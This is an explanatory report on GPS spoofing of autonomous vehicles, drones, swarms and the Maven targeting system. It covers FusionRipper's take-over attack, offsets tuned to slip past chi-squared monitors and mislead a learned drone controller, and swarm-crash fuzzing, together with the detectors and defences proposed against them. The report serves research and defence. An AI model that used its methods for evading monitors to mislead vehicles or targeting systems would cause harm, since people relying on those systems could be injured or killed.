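| Uncertainty of the prediction | 1 metre | 0.1 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| Chi-squared value | 1.13 | 2.23 |
| Shift towards the false position | 0.75 metres | 1.5 centimetres |
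| Largest false offset that passes the test | 2.77 metres | 1.97 metres |

Both filters accept the false measurement, but the estimate from the filter with higher position uncertainty moves 50 times as far. The chi-squared test rejects large jumps. Only a low gain protects against a small offset, and the gain is low only when the filter's position uncertainty is already low.

An accurate second sensor can correct the error. Suppose a laser system with a typical error of 0.1 metres reports the true position to the filter whose estimate moved 0.75 metres. That filter's P has fallen to 0.5, so the gain is 0.5/0.51, or 0.98, and the estimate returns to within 1.5 centimetres of the true position.

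This works only if the filter accepts the laser reading. The formula for the new P does not contain the measurement z, so an accepted reading lowers the uncertainty by the same amount whether it is true or false. The chi-squared test also compares each reading with the filter's own estimate, which may itself be wrong. Suppose that a series of false readings has pulled the estimate 1 metre away from the truth while the uncertainty has shrunk to 0.3 metres. A correct laser reading then gives

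χ² = 1² / (0.3² + 0.1²) = 10

and the filter rejects it. A GPS reading that matches the false estimate passes easily.

### FusionRipper and the take-over effect

Shen and colleagues studied the fusion software of Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that was already in use in a taxi service. The software received inertial data 200 times a second, a laser position five times a second and a GPS position once a second. The laser system found its position by matching the surroundings to a stored map. Apollo used a Kalman filter to combine these inputs into a position estimate accurate to about 5 centimetres. This design was typical, as 14 of the 18 recent robotics papers the team surveyed used the same kind of filter.

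The researchers first had a computer search for the false GPS positions that would push the car's estimated position furthest sideways within ten seconds. On a recorded drive in California, 71 percent of these attempts moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres, while a car has to be about 90 centimetres off to leave a local road. The first false reading could shift the estimate by 6 centimetres at most, and five laser readings arrived before the second. On artificial sensor data without noise, no attempt shifted the estimate by more than 8 centimetres.

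But about 14 percent of the attempts on the real drive moved the estimate by more than 2 metres. In these cases the error grew exponentially, because the filter had begun to reject the laser readings as outliers, which left GPS as the only source of position. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

False GPS tended to override the other sensors when the filter's own uncertainty was high or when the laser system reported low confidence in its position. GPS still reported its normal uncertainty, so the filter gave it more weight than usual. These moments come from ordinary sensor noise and imperfect laser matching, which is why they never appeared in the artificial data. Rain, fog and outdated maps, all of which can be present on a battlefield, make laser matching worse.

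The team then built an attack, FusionRipper, that waits for such a moment and exploits it. They tested it on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a dataset by the South Korean university KAIST. For the Korean drives they gave the laser system perfect positions, which made the attack harder. When the attack could last two minutes and used the best settings for each drive, at least 97 percent of attempts on every drive produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3 percent produced one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane. On the Apollo drive, recorded in California, false positions chosen at random produced errors that large in only 3.7 and 0.2 percent of attempts, respectively.

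The researchers picked those best settings after seeing the results. When they instead chose settings using four of the Korean drives and tested them on the fifth, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent, which better reflect what an attacker could expect.

The team also tested a less accurate program, which researchers at ETH Zürich had developed for drones, and it did worse. It was accurate to only about 1.2 metres on the California drive, and even random false positions put the car off the road in 96 percent of attempts. This fits the worked example, in which the uncertain filter moved much further. But the team had tuned the program themselves and described it as very unstable, so a well-tuned drone might do considerably better.

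There are several reasons not to apply these rates directly to military vehicles. The study covered civilian cars, and the researchers never spoofed a real one. They fed false positions into the software along with recorded data, and also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier and a traffic sign. Apollo's was the only production software they could obtain. They assumed that the attacker followed close behind the car and could measure its position precisely. Such tracking is plausible on a public road but much harder with a drone over a front line, and the drone may also use encrypted signals.

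Later work removed some of these limits. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that acceleration and fast cruising also make a take-over more likely, whereas the 2020 study had found no significant effect from the inertial measurements. In the new tests, FusionRipper had a success rate of 59.5 percent for making the car leave the road and 45.5 percent for making it enter the oncoming lane. An attack that took the car's motion into account raised these rates to 82 and 73.5 percent. It did not need a car following the victim, and the paper also reports tests on real vehicles. FusionRipper's rates in 2020 were much higher, at 97 and 91.3 percent, so the success rate evidently depends a great deal on the drive and the set-up.

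The laser system can also be attacked. *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on laser-based positioning, reports that gradually manipulating what the laser detects near the vehicle caused position errors of up to 23 metres, even in experiments that included a Kalman filter.

The industry was slow to respond at first. In a 2021 article for Synced, an AI news site, the FusionRipper researchers wrote that they had warned 29 companies before publishing, and that 17 had started to investigate and one was working on a fix. Zhang and colleagues report that Apollo kept the same fusion software through version 10.0, but they do not say whether Baidu changed it in response to FusionRipper.

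### Checking the result with a camera

Apollo's cameras could have detected the car leaving its lane, but the software used lane detection only to calibrate the cameras. It relied on the fused position alone to determine where the car was on the road.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called LD3, which uses the camera to measure the car's distance from the centre of its lane and checks the fused position against that measurement. If the two disagree too much, LD3 stops the car within the lane. On recorded drives, it detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. It also worked in a simulator and on a full-size self-driving test chassis.

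LD3 keeps lane markings out of the sensor fusion, so a false GPS position cannot cause the software to reject them as outliers, as it could if they were simply another input to the filter. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to stay below its alarm threshold could not push the car out of its lane. The experiments did not include an attacker who deceives GPS and the camera at the same time.

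The defence also needs lane markings, which are often missing at intersections. The researchers considered this a small gap, because only 15 of 1,813 attack starting points led to success on a stretch without markings. They explained that an attacker cannot choose where a take-over happens. Zhang and colleagues' later findings weaken this argument, because turning and accelerating from a standstill are among the movements that make a take-over more likely, and cars often do both at intersections.

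Detecting an attack does not restore the correct position. Shen and colleagues warned in 2020 that a car might have to stop in the middle of a motorway because it could no longer locate the hard shoulder. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to keep the car driving after an attack. Their software also detects spoofing with a camera and a detailed map, but then calculates a corrected position from several sources. They tested it in a simulator and on a public dataset.

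A drone has no lane to check its position against, but it could use image or terrain matching, described earlier as backups to GPS. The FusionRipper results suggest comparing such a backup with the fused position separately. If the backup only goes into the filter, the filter can reject it as it rejected the laser data.

### A drone with a learned controller

Even an error too small to cause a take-over can do harm if the software that steers the vehicle reacts badly to it. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, studied this with a simulated four-rotor drone. A Kalman filter estimated position and velocity from inertial and satellite data, and a neural network used those estimates to choose the drone's next velocity. Panda had trained the network to reach a goal without hitting other aircraft, using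 reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

A monitor checked every satellite position with a version of the chi-squared test. The disagreement that it measured was a sum:

disagreement = error already in the prediction + ordinary noise + false offset

A false offset is statistically acceptable if the square of this sum, divided by the expected variance, stays below the threshold. Panda set the threshold from the largest disagreement that normal flight should produce. This leaves room for a false offset whenever the other two terms are below their maximum, which is most of the time. A lower threshold would leave less room but reject more genuine measurements.

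An accepted offset δ shifts the estimated position by K × δ. The network therefore receives a wrong distance to the goal and to the nearest obstacle, and gives a different command. For small errors,

change in command ≈ S × K × δ

where S describes how strongly the network's command responds to a change in the estimate. Panda proved that if the expected outcome depends on the command in a direction that a false position can influence, some offset that passes the monitor will make the outcome worse. The proof does not say how much worse, and the loss could be tiny.

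Panda used an optimisation program to search for false offsets that did the most damage while setting off the fewest alarms. Without spoofing, about 98 percent of missions succeeded. With the two attacks chosen from the search, 28 to 29 percent did, and the median collision rate rose from about 2 percent to between 70 and 72 percent. Simpler attacks did less harm; a plain added offset, for example, reduced mission success to about 45 percent.

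The monitors missed most of the attacks from the search. Panda measured several detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked sample a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that examined the filter's disagreements scored close to 1.0 against false offsets that rose and fell in a regular wave, but only 0.50 to 0.56 against the attacks from the search. Two neural networks that looked for unusual flight behaviour flagged only 10 to 15 percent of the attacked flights.

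Part of the damage probably comes from how the simulated drone located obstacles. The software subtracted the drone's estimated position from each obstacle's position on the map, so an error of half a metre in the estimate put every obstacle half a metre from its true position relative to the drone. A drone that measured its distance to obstacles directly with a camera or radar would avoid that error, though it would still fly towards a slightly wrong goal. Since most failed missions in the simulation seem to have ended in collisions, direct measurement might help a good deal.

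The search also gave the attacker a large advantage, because it could fly the same simulated drone repeatedly against an unchanging controller and keep whatever worked. To do the same, an enemy would need a captured drone or an accurate copy of its software. This is plausible, since Panda notes that the structure of the position filter may be available in open-source flight software, but the trained network is harder to obtain. The study does not show how well an attack found on one network would work on another.

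Panda found one possible warning sign. During training, a second network learned to predict how well a flight would go, and under attack the flights tended to go worse than it predicted. The difference was visible in averages over whole flights but hard to see at individual steps, and a warning at the end of a flight is too late to prevent a collision. The calculation also used the drone's true distance from obstacles, which its onboard computer might not have.

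### Learned spoofing detectors

Other researchers have trained neural networks specifically to recognise spoofing. Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025) simulated aircraft landing at random places around the world in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, and trained their detectors on more than 67,000 sequences of satellite measurements. The best detector was wrong 0.16 percent of the time. It made more mistakes when the false position drifted smoothly (0.31 percent) than when it jumped (0.03 percent).

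But the same simulator produced both the training and test data, using the same two kinds of attack. The researchers say that real-world use needs further investigation. Results on unfamiliar data can be much worse. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reports that an earlier deep-learning detector, designed to work across datasets, was only 44 percent accurate on a dataset it had not been trained on, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

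*Self-supervised federated GNSS spoofing detection with opportunistic data* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) tested a detector on real spoofing signals, recorded with six smartphones over 85 drives at Jammertest 2024, an open-air test of jamming and spoofing in Norway. The detector combined signal properties, such as strength, with positions from mobile networks and motion sensors. Its AUC was 0.874, compared with 0.835 for an older method that did not use signal properties. On drives left out of training, its AUC was almost the same, at 0.867. But the detector did poorly on phone models missing from the training data, possibly because phones differ in how they measure signal strength. A force with several types of receiver might therefore have to collect training data for each.

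Moving a detector to a new location can also increase false alarms. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained a detector on data from a real vehicle. It compares how far the vehicle has moved according to GNSS and according to its own motion sensors, and tracks how the difference changes over ten readings. In tests on data of the same kind, it missed 4.3 percent of attacked samples and raised false alarms on 0.9 percent of normal ones. They then tested it, without retraining, at another location where trees partly blocked the sky. It missed only 0.06 percent of attacked samples, but the false-alarm rate rose to 12.6 percent. Four other types of neural network also had false-alarm rates between 9 and 13 percent there.

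If such a detector gave one verdict a second, the increase would raise its false alarms from 31 to about 450 an hour. Many would come in clusters, but a crew would still soon learn to ignore them. The detector's scores separated attacked from normal samples almost perfectly at the new location, so a higher alarm threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. Choosing that threshold requires recordings from the new location that are known to be free of spoofing, and an army moving into contested territory may not have them.

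The low miss rate there is also weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a more careful attacker. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that a false track can pass cross-sensor checks if it agrees with the vehicle's real motion and with the road network. A detector like that of Sabir and colleagues would then find almost no difference between the two measured distances. Some inertial monitors in civil aviation have a proven bound on the risk of missing such an attack, but an error rate measured on test data provides no such guarantee.

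## Drone swarms: experiments in which one false position misled other drones

In the sensor-fusion experiments, false data misled each vehicle about its own position. In a swarm, one drone's false position can also harm another drone whose receiver works correctly, because every drone steers partly by the positions its neighbours report. In *SwarmFuzz*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) falsified the GPS position of one drone in simulated swarms, and a different drone crashed. They extended the work in June 2026 with *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*.

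### How a distributed swarm steers

In a centralised swarm, one computer directs all the drones and is a single point of failure. In a distributed swarm, which has no such computer, each drone continually repeats four steps: it reads its position and velocity from its sensors, sends them to the other drones, calculates its distance and speed relative to each drone, and works out its next movement.

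That movement has to serve three goals, which are reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the formation together. The software calculates a velocity for each goal and adds them up:

command = velocity towards the destination + velocity away from obstacles and close neighbours + velocity towards distant neighbours

The three velocities often point in different directions, so designers give each goal a weight. They tune the weights for normal flight, when the reported positions are roughly right.

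### The five-drone example

Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of five drones flying to a delivery point. Drone 5 is steering around an obstacle when false GPS data make drone 4 appear further away than it is. To close the gap, drone 5's software adds a velocity towards drone 4. The combined velocity points at the obstacle, and drone 5 hits it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that collision avoidance moves drone 5 to the right at 2 metres per second. Drone 4 is 10 metres to its left and attracts it at 0.1 metres per second for every metre of distance, or 1 metre per second. Drone 5 therefore moves right at 1 metre per second, which is enough to clear the obstacle. If a false position puts drone 4 another 10 metres to the left, the attraction doubles, the two velocities cancel, and drone 5 flies straight into the obstacle. A larger error would take drone 5 safely past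 the obstacle on the left.

Drone 5 has the correct coordinates for itself and the obstacle throughout. It crashes because the formation rule cancels out the avoidance rule.

A neighbouring drone can move further than the false offset. *May the Swarm Be With You* (2022), a short early report by the same researchers, examined missions in which a drone would normally have passed 5 to 10 metres from the obstacle. A 5-metre offset in another drone's position still caused a crash in about 16 percent of those missions. The report does not establish why. A small push may be enough to make a drone that is about to pass an obstacle on one side take a very different path.

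After such a crash, investigators would start with drone 5, whose receiver and software have no fault. Drone 4 has hit nothing and is only slightly off course. It sent every drone the same false position, so comparing the drones' messages would not help either. Many methods of finding an unreliable member of a group look for one that sends different data to different members.

Detectors designed for a single drone would probably miss the error too. According to Yao and colleagues, most ignore offsets below 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large and a stricter limit would cause false alarms. A 10-metre offset passes the usual chi-squared test if the combined uncertainty of the GPS reading and the filter's prediction is more than about 5.1 metres. A drone flying alone can usually tolerate such an error. But the 10-metre figure rests on a 2008 standard for civil GPS, and receivers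 are now typically accurate to a few metres. A stricter detector might catch a 10-metre offset, though a 5-metre offset would be harder to detect.

### How often the searches found a crash

The researchers tested two published control algorithms in SwarmLab, a swarm simulator. The Vicsek algorithm, from 2018, prioritizes keeping the formation, and its designers had flown it on 30 real drones. In the simulation, its swarm flew 233.5 metres to a destination, with one obstacle about halfway along the route. The Olfati-Saber algorithm, from 2002, prioritizes avoiding collisions. Its swarm explored a square 300 metres across containing 14 obstacles.

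The swarms had 5, 10 or 15 drones, and the false offset was 5 or 10 metres. The researchers ran 100 missions for each combination, with random starting positions. Without false data, no drone crashed in any mission.

They then used fuzzing, which tests software by trying many inputs until something fails. Their first tool estimated which drones most influenced their neighbours, then adjusted the timing of the false position step by step to bring another drone closer to the obstacle. It found nothing with the Olfati-Saber algorithm because its estimate of influence did not suit every swarm layout and its steps could overshoot.

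The second tool compares a normal flight with one under the strongest deception allowed. If a drone passes an obstacle on opposite sides in the two flights, some amount of deception in between should make it hit the obstacle, so the tool narrows the range until it finds that amount.

| Swarm size and false offset | First tool, Vicsek | Second tool, Vicsek | Second tool, Olfati-Saber |
|---|---|---|---|
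| 5 drones, 5 metres | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 5 drones, 10 metres | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 drones, 5 metres | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 10 drones, 10 metres | 59% | 65% | 99% |
| 15 drones, 5 metres | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 15 drones, 10 metres | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Average | 48.8% | 60.2% | 86.5% |

Each figure is the share of missions in which the tool found at least one false position that harmed a drone other than the one it deceived. An attacker with a single attempt would do much worse, because the tools could repeat the same mission many times. With five drones and a 10-metre offset, choosing the drones and the timing at random worked in 8 percent of missions, compared with 49 percent for the first tool.

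A mission may still be unsafe when a search finds no weakness in it, although the 2023 paper treated such missions as resilient. The first tool found no weakness in any Olfati-Saber mission, but the second then found one in 86.5 percent of them.

The 86.5 percent figure from the 2026 study includes drones that stopped making progress towards their destination, as well as crashes. The two algorithms were also tested on different missions, so the figures don't show which is safer.

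Attacks succeeded more often against larger swarms, mainly because those swarms were denser. All the swarms started within the same 50-metre range, so a larger one was more likely to have a drone pass close to the obstacle. Yao and colleagues found that at least one drone came within 4 metres of it in 20 percent of missions with five drones, 65 percent with ten and 98 percent with fifteen. A larger swarm also gives the search more pairs of a deceived drone and a possible victim to choose from, with 20 pairs for five drones and 210 for fifteen. A large swarm that kept its drones further apart might be much less vulnerable, but the experiments did not test this.

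All the results come from simulation. The researchers added the offset in software and left out wind and other disturbances. They assumed that the attacker knows the swarm's route, its control algorithm and the obstacle's coordinates. An attacker might learn the route and the algorithm from a captured drone, but would find it harder to predict the route if the swarm changes its plans in flight.

The attacker must also deceive one drone without affecting the others. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) cites the designers of another swarm attack, who consider it "not practical" to target every drone individually. Deceiving only one drone is easier, but if the drones fly tens of metres apart, the transmitter would probably have to be within tens of metres of its target. In *Breaking the Formation*, by contrast, Ranganathan,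 Belfki and Closas think it reasonable to assume that spoofing reaches only part of a swarm, because a swarm can cover a large area. A faulty receiver could also give one drone a false position without an attack.

Abima, Bashir and colleagues write in *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms* that these weaknesses "remain insufficiently examined" compared with the spoofing of single drones.

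### Changing the control weights

Yao and colleagues suggest that designers allow for false sensor data when tuning the weights and choose formations carefully for large swarms. Yao and colleagues did not test either measure.

Giving collision avoidance more weight would probably have saved drone 5, but the results for the Olfati-Saber algorithm suggest this is not enough. That algorithm already puts avoidance first, and its drones collided with one another instead. In one type of crash, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle. The drone stopped to avoid the obstacle, its neighbours hemmed it in, and another drone flew into it. In another type, two drones collided when their paths crossed while one was swerving around an obstacle and the other was exploring.

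These crashes show how an error spreads beyond the first neighbour. The drone that stopped was reporting its true position, so a check of its GPS data would have found nothing wrong, even though its movement was a result of the false data.

### Measuring distances directly

Both algorithms avoided collisions using GPS positions alone. In 2023 the researchers knew of no mainstream distributed swarm that used other sensors to verify its neighbours' positions. A drone could do this by measuring the distance to each neighbour with short radio pulses and comparing the result with the reported positions:

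mismatch = distance between reported positions − measured distance

If drone 4 is 10 metres away but reports a position 20 metres away in the same direction, the measured and reported distances differ by 10 metres. Comparing distances is a much weaker check when the error is sideways. A sideways offset of 5 metres changes a distance of 10 metres to √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 metres, and a distance of 50 metres to only about 50.25 metres. The swarm therefore needs measurements from neighbours in several directions.

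If the measured distance between two drones doesn't match their reported positions, either drone could be wrong. *SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote to decide which. One drone collects all the reported positions and measured distances, and flags any drone whose position conflicts with more neighbours than it agrees with. It then calculates a new position for the flagged drone from its distances to the others. Because the vote depends on measured distances, it avoids the weakness of methods that only compare messages.

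The method needs more than half the drones to have correct positions, and it assumes perfect communication. In simulations where just over half the drones had correct positions, the error after correction averaged about 19 metres in the smallest swarms and 0.28 metres in the largest. In the smallest swarms, the remaining error could therefore be larger than the 5- or 10-metre offset the method was meant to remove.

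Several hostile drones can mislead such a vote by coordinating false position reports. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers hostile drones that do this around a drone reporting correctly, so that its report looks like the false one. The paper's software checks whether any arrangement of the drones fits the reported positions and distances, then tests suspected drones in small groups. In simulations it identified hostile drones considerably more often than earlier methods. But in its published form, the error it tolerates grows with the maximum distance the drones can measure. With a maximum of 100 metres, it would accept the 10-metre offset that made drone 5 crash. The researchers note that users can adjust the tolerance to suit their equipment.

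*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes a more precise method. It combines measured distances with the positions of a few drones that can locate themselves without GPS, for example by recognising landmarks with a camera. In simulation, it reliably identified which drones had a false position once the offset exceeded about 1.5 metres.

The simulation assumed a typical GPS error of half a metre, which is optimistic for one receiver's absolute position. It is more plausible for comparisons within a swarm, because receivers close together share many of the same errors, such as atmospheric delays. A 5-metre offset that looks normal on one drone can therefore stand out when that drone is compared with its neighbours. For the same reason, measured distances alone cannot reveal an error that all the drones share.

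None of these studies reproduced the crashes that Yao and colleagues found, so it is still unclear how many of those crashes ranging would prevent. Using measured distances in the formation rule would stop drone 5 from reacting to a false report. But drone 4 would still steer by its false position and might actually move away, and drone 5 would then follow it. The swarm would need to identify drone 4 quickly and stop using it as a reference.

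### From swarms to dispersed units

Vehicles, ships and infantry units also exchange positions and arrange themselves around one another. As with the drones, a neighbour's false position can cause a unit to make a bad decision even if its own receiver works perfectly. But a 10-metre error that matters to drones passing a few metres from an obstacle hardly matters to vehicles a kilometre apart.

A closer parallel is an experiment by Ranganathan and colleagues, in which simulated drones divided an area between them for surveillance. Each drone took the part closer to it than to any other drone, moved to the centre of that part and repeated this until the shares were nearly equal. When one drone had a false position, its neighbours divided the area wrongly. In some cases the swarm flew about five times its normal total distance, and the final arrangement could leave gaps. When the false position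 was slightly off, the distance at most doubled.

The same could happen on the ground. Suppose three units watch a front 30 kilometres long, each covering 5 kilometres on either side, and software assigns them to kilometres 5, 15 and 25. If the middle unit's receiver places it 4 kilometres too far east, its display will show kilometre 15 when it is at kilometre 11, and it will stop there. The map will show the whole front covered, but nobody will be watching between kilometres 16 and 20.

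The gap is as wide as the position error, so only a large error seriously harms units this far apart. Large errors are easier to catch with inertial navigation or a look at the terrain. Commanders also have minutes or hours to question a neighbour's position, while a drone in a swarm may have seconds. But the short-range radios that could check distances in a swarm would not reach across several kilometres, and hills may block the view. Dispersed units would need radar, long-range radio measurements or a report from someone who can see the neighbouring unit.

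## The shared picture: Maven Smart System and joint command networks

Drones in a swarm exchange positions directly, while higher commands collect positions from many sources on one map. Software then uses the map to suggest what to attack and with which weapon. The main American system of this kind is Maven Smart System. One false position on such a map can affect units that were never near the spoofing that caused it.

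### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to find objects in drone video. Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by the data company Palantir, grew out of that project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform in detail, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

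The platform takes in drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Image-recognition models search the video and images and mark possible targets on the user's screen with yellow boxes. When the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models summarise documents and answer questions in plain English.

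Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Its users include the Joint Staff, the regional commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies. Palantir says the number of users doubles every six months, and CSIS infers a total of about 80,000 a year later. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing, not about how often the targets were right.

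Maven is also part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a larger effort to link sensors and weapons across the services. It is meant to let a Navy radar, for example, supply a target for an Army rocket launcher. The Pentagon has pursued CJADC2 since 2019 and has asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent acquisition programme in March 2026. A year earlier, GAO had found that the department still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals for it.

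The war with Iran was Maven's largest test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Neither total distinguishes targets the software suggested from those people had already listed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

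Other countries, including Russia, China and Israel, are adopting similar tools. Palantir also sells MetaConstellation, a platform that combines satellite images, radar and AIS reports from ships. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how its users can set rules that trigger automatic notifications. A false AIS position could presumably trigger one.

### Where position and time enter

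Software like Maven needs coordinates and time stamps to determine which reports concern the same object, where friendly units are, which weapon can reach a target, and whether a strike would endanger friendly troops or civilians.

A wrong time stamp alone can make the software recommend the wrong weapon. Suppose two armed drones fly at 200 kilometres per hour. Drone B is 40 kilometres from the target. Drone A was 30 kilometres away nine minutes ago but has been flying away since, so it is now 60 kilometres away. If A's last report carries the correct time, the software can detect that it is old. If a clock error makes the report look current, the software calculates a flight time of nine minutes for A and twelve for B, and recommends A. The strike then takes 18 minutes instead of 12, and in the extra time a lorry driving at 60 kilometres per hour gets six kilometres further.

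A source whose clock runs ahead causes a similar problem on the map. Software that keeps the report with the latest timestamp for each object will keep that source's reports over fresher ones from other sources.

The shared picture can help prevent friendly fire. On 5 December 2001, an American controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, was directing an air strike with a handheld GPS unit. The Washington Post reported the following March that the unit displayed its own position instead of the target's after the controller changed the battery. The controller passed on those coordinates, and a guided bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. The receiver and the bomb had both worked correctly. Software that compared the target's coordinates with the positions of friendly units could have detected the match and stopped the strike.

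That protection depends on friendly units' reported positions, which usually come from GPS. Spoofing can therefore make a unit appear to be a safe distance from a strike that is about to land on it.

### Matching reports to tracks

Public descriptions of Maven do not explain how it matches reports to tracks, but the standard method is a form of the chi-squared test. For two reports, the software calculates

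D² = d² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where d is the distance between the two reported positions, and s₁ and s₂ are the typical errors of the two sensors in each direction. If D² is below a threshold, the software treats the reports as one object. A common threshold for positions on a map is 9.21. If only ordinary random errors are present, two reports on the same object exceed it 1 percent of the time.

Suppose that two drones observe one parked vehicle, each with a typical error of 10 metres. Spoofing shifts the second drone's reports by 100 metres. Leaving out the random errors,

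D² = 100² / (10² + 10²) = 50

which is far above 9.21, so one vehicle becomes two tracks. A planner may send a weapon against each. If the first one destroys the vehicle, the map still shows an enemy 100 metres away.

With an offset of 30 metres,

D² = 30² / (10² + 10²) = 4.5

and the software merges the reports. Because it trusts both drones equally, it puts the vehicle halfway between the two positions, 15 metres from the truth. It also calculates that the typical error has fallen from 10 metres to 10/√2, or about 7. The smaller offset therefore does more lasting harm in one respect, since the large one leaves a duplicate that somebody may notice. The largest offset that passes is about 43 metres, which puts the merged position more than 21 metres off.

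The same test helps to identify friendly vehicles. When a camera detects an unknown vehicle, the software can look for a friendly unit reporting a position nearby. If spoofing has shifted the friendly unit's report by 100 metres, the test finds no match, and the vehicle on camera remains unidentified. An offset can also produce a wrong match. If an enemy vehicle is 100 metres from a friendly one and an error moves its reported position 80 metres closer, D² is only 2. Real systems reduce both risks by also comparing speed, heading, vehicle type and identification signals.

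Engineers also look for constant offsets between sensors, a process called registration. If two drones see the same 50 vehicles and the second reports each one about 100 metres further east, the average difference gives the offset to within about two metres, but it doesn't show which drone is wrong. If the software uses the spoofed drone as its reference, it will shift the good drone's data by 100 metres to match. If spoofing has shifted both drones' positions equally, comparing them won't reveal the error.

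### Why more reports do not cure a shared error

With 179 data sources, it is natural to expect errors to average out. Whether they do depends on how far the sources share them. Suppose that N reports each have a typical error s, and that the correlation between the errors of any two reports is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance, or squared typical error, of the average is the sum of all the individual and shared terms divided by N²:

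variance = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at r·s². The table below shows the typical error of the average for s = 10 metres. In the last column, every report also has a constant offset of 30 metres.

| Number of reports | Independent errors (r = 0) | Half-shared errors (r = 0.5) | Independent errors plus a common 30-metre offset |
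|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 10 m | 31.6 m |
| 10 | 3.2 m | 7.4 m | 30.2 m |
| 100 | 1.0 m | 7.1 m | 30.0 m |
| 1,000 | 0.3 m | 7.1 m | 30.0 m |

If the errors in the reports have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred reports reduces the error about as much as averaging two independent ones. Such correlations are common. Several analysts may have used the same map, or one drone's detection may reach the command through three different feeds and look like three detections. If all the reports are copies of one, the correlation is 1 and averaging does not reduce the error at all.

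Designers can measure an ordinary correlation from past data and allow for it. A spoofed offset is worse because it is not part of s or r. In the last column, software that assumes independent errors would report the target's position as accurate to one metre when it is 30 metres off.

That false confidence makes the error hard to correct. Suppose a hundred spoofed reports have produced this estimate, and an accurate source then reports the target's true position with a typical error of 10 metres. The software gives the new report about 1 percent of the weight, so the estimate moves 30 centimetres. If the spoofed reports shared an offset of 40 metres instead of 30, the new report would fail the matching test and become a second track. Shen and colleagues saw much the same in self-driving car software, which rejected correct laser readings once false GPS data had taken over its position estimate.

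Protection against false position data therefore depends on how many independent positioning methods the sources use. For Maven, this number is not public. Satellite images would probably be a good check, because a transmitter that deceives drones over a battlefield is unlikely to mislead a satellite above it. But the check helps only if someone compares the images with the other reports before the software merges them.

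### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in the south-east of the country. Breaking Defense gives the death toll as at least 175. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials told The New York Times an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible.

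The error was in the data about the building's use, and none of the published accounts suggests that GPS was at fault. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. At some point between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the target coordinates.

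An intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the relevant computer systems did not communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck it for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the platform gave the timely warning that data integrity partly depends on, but officials overrode it.

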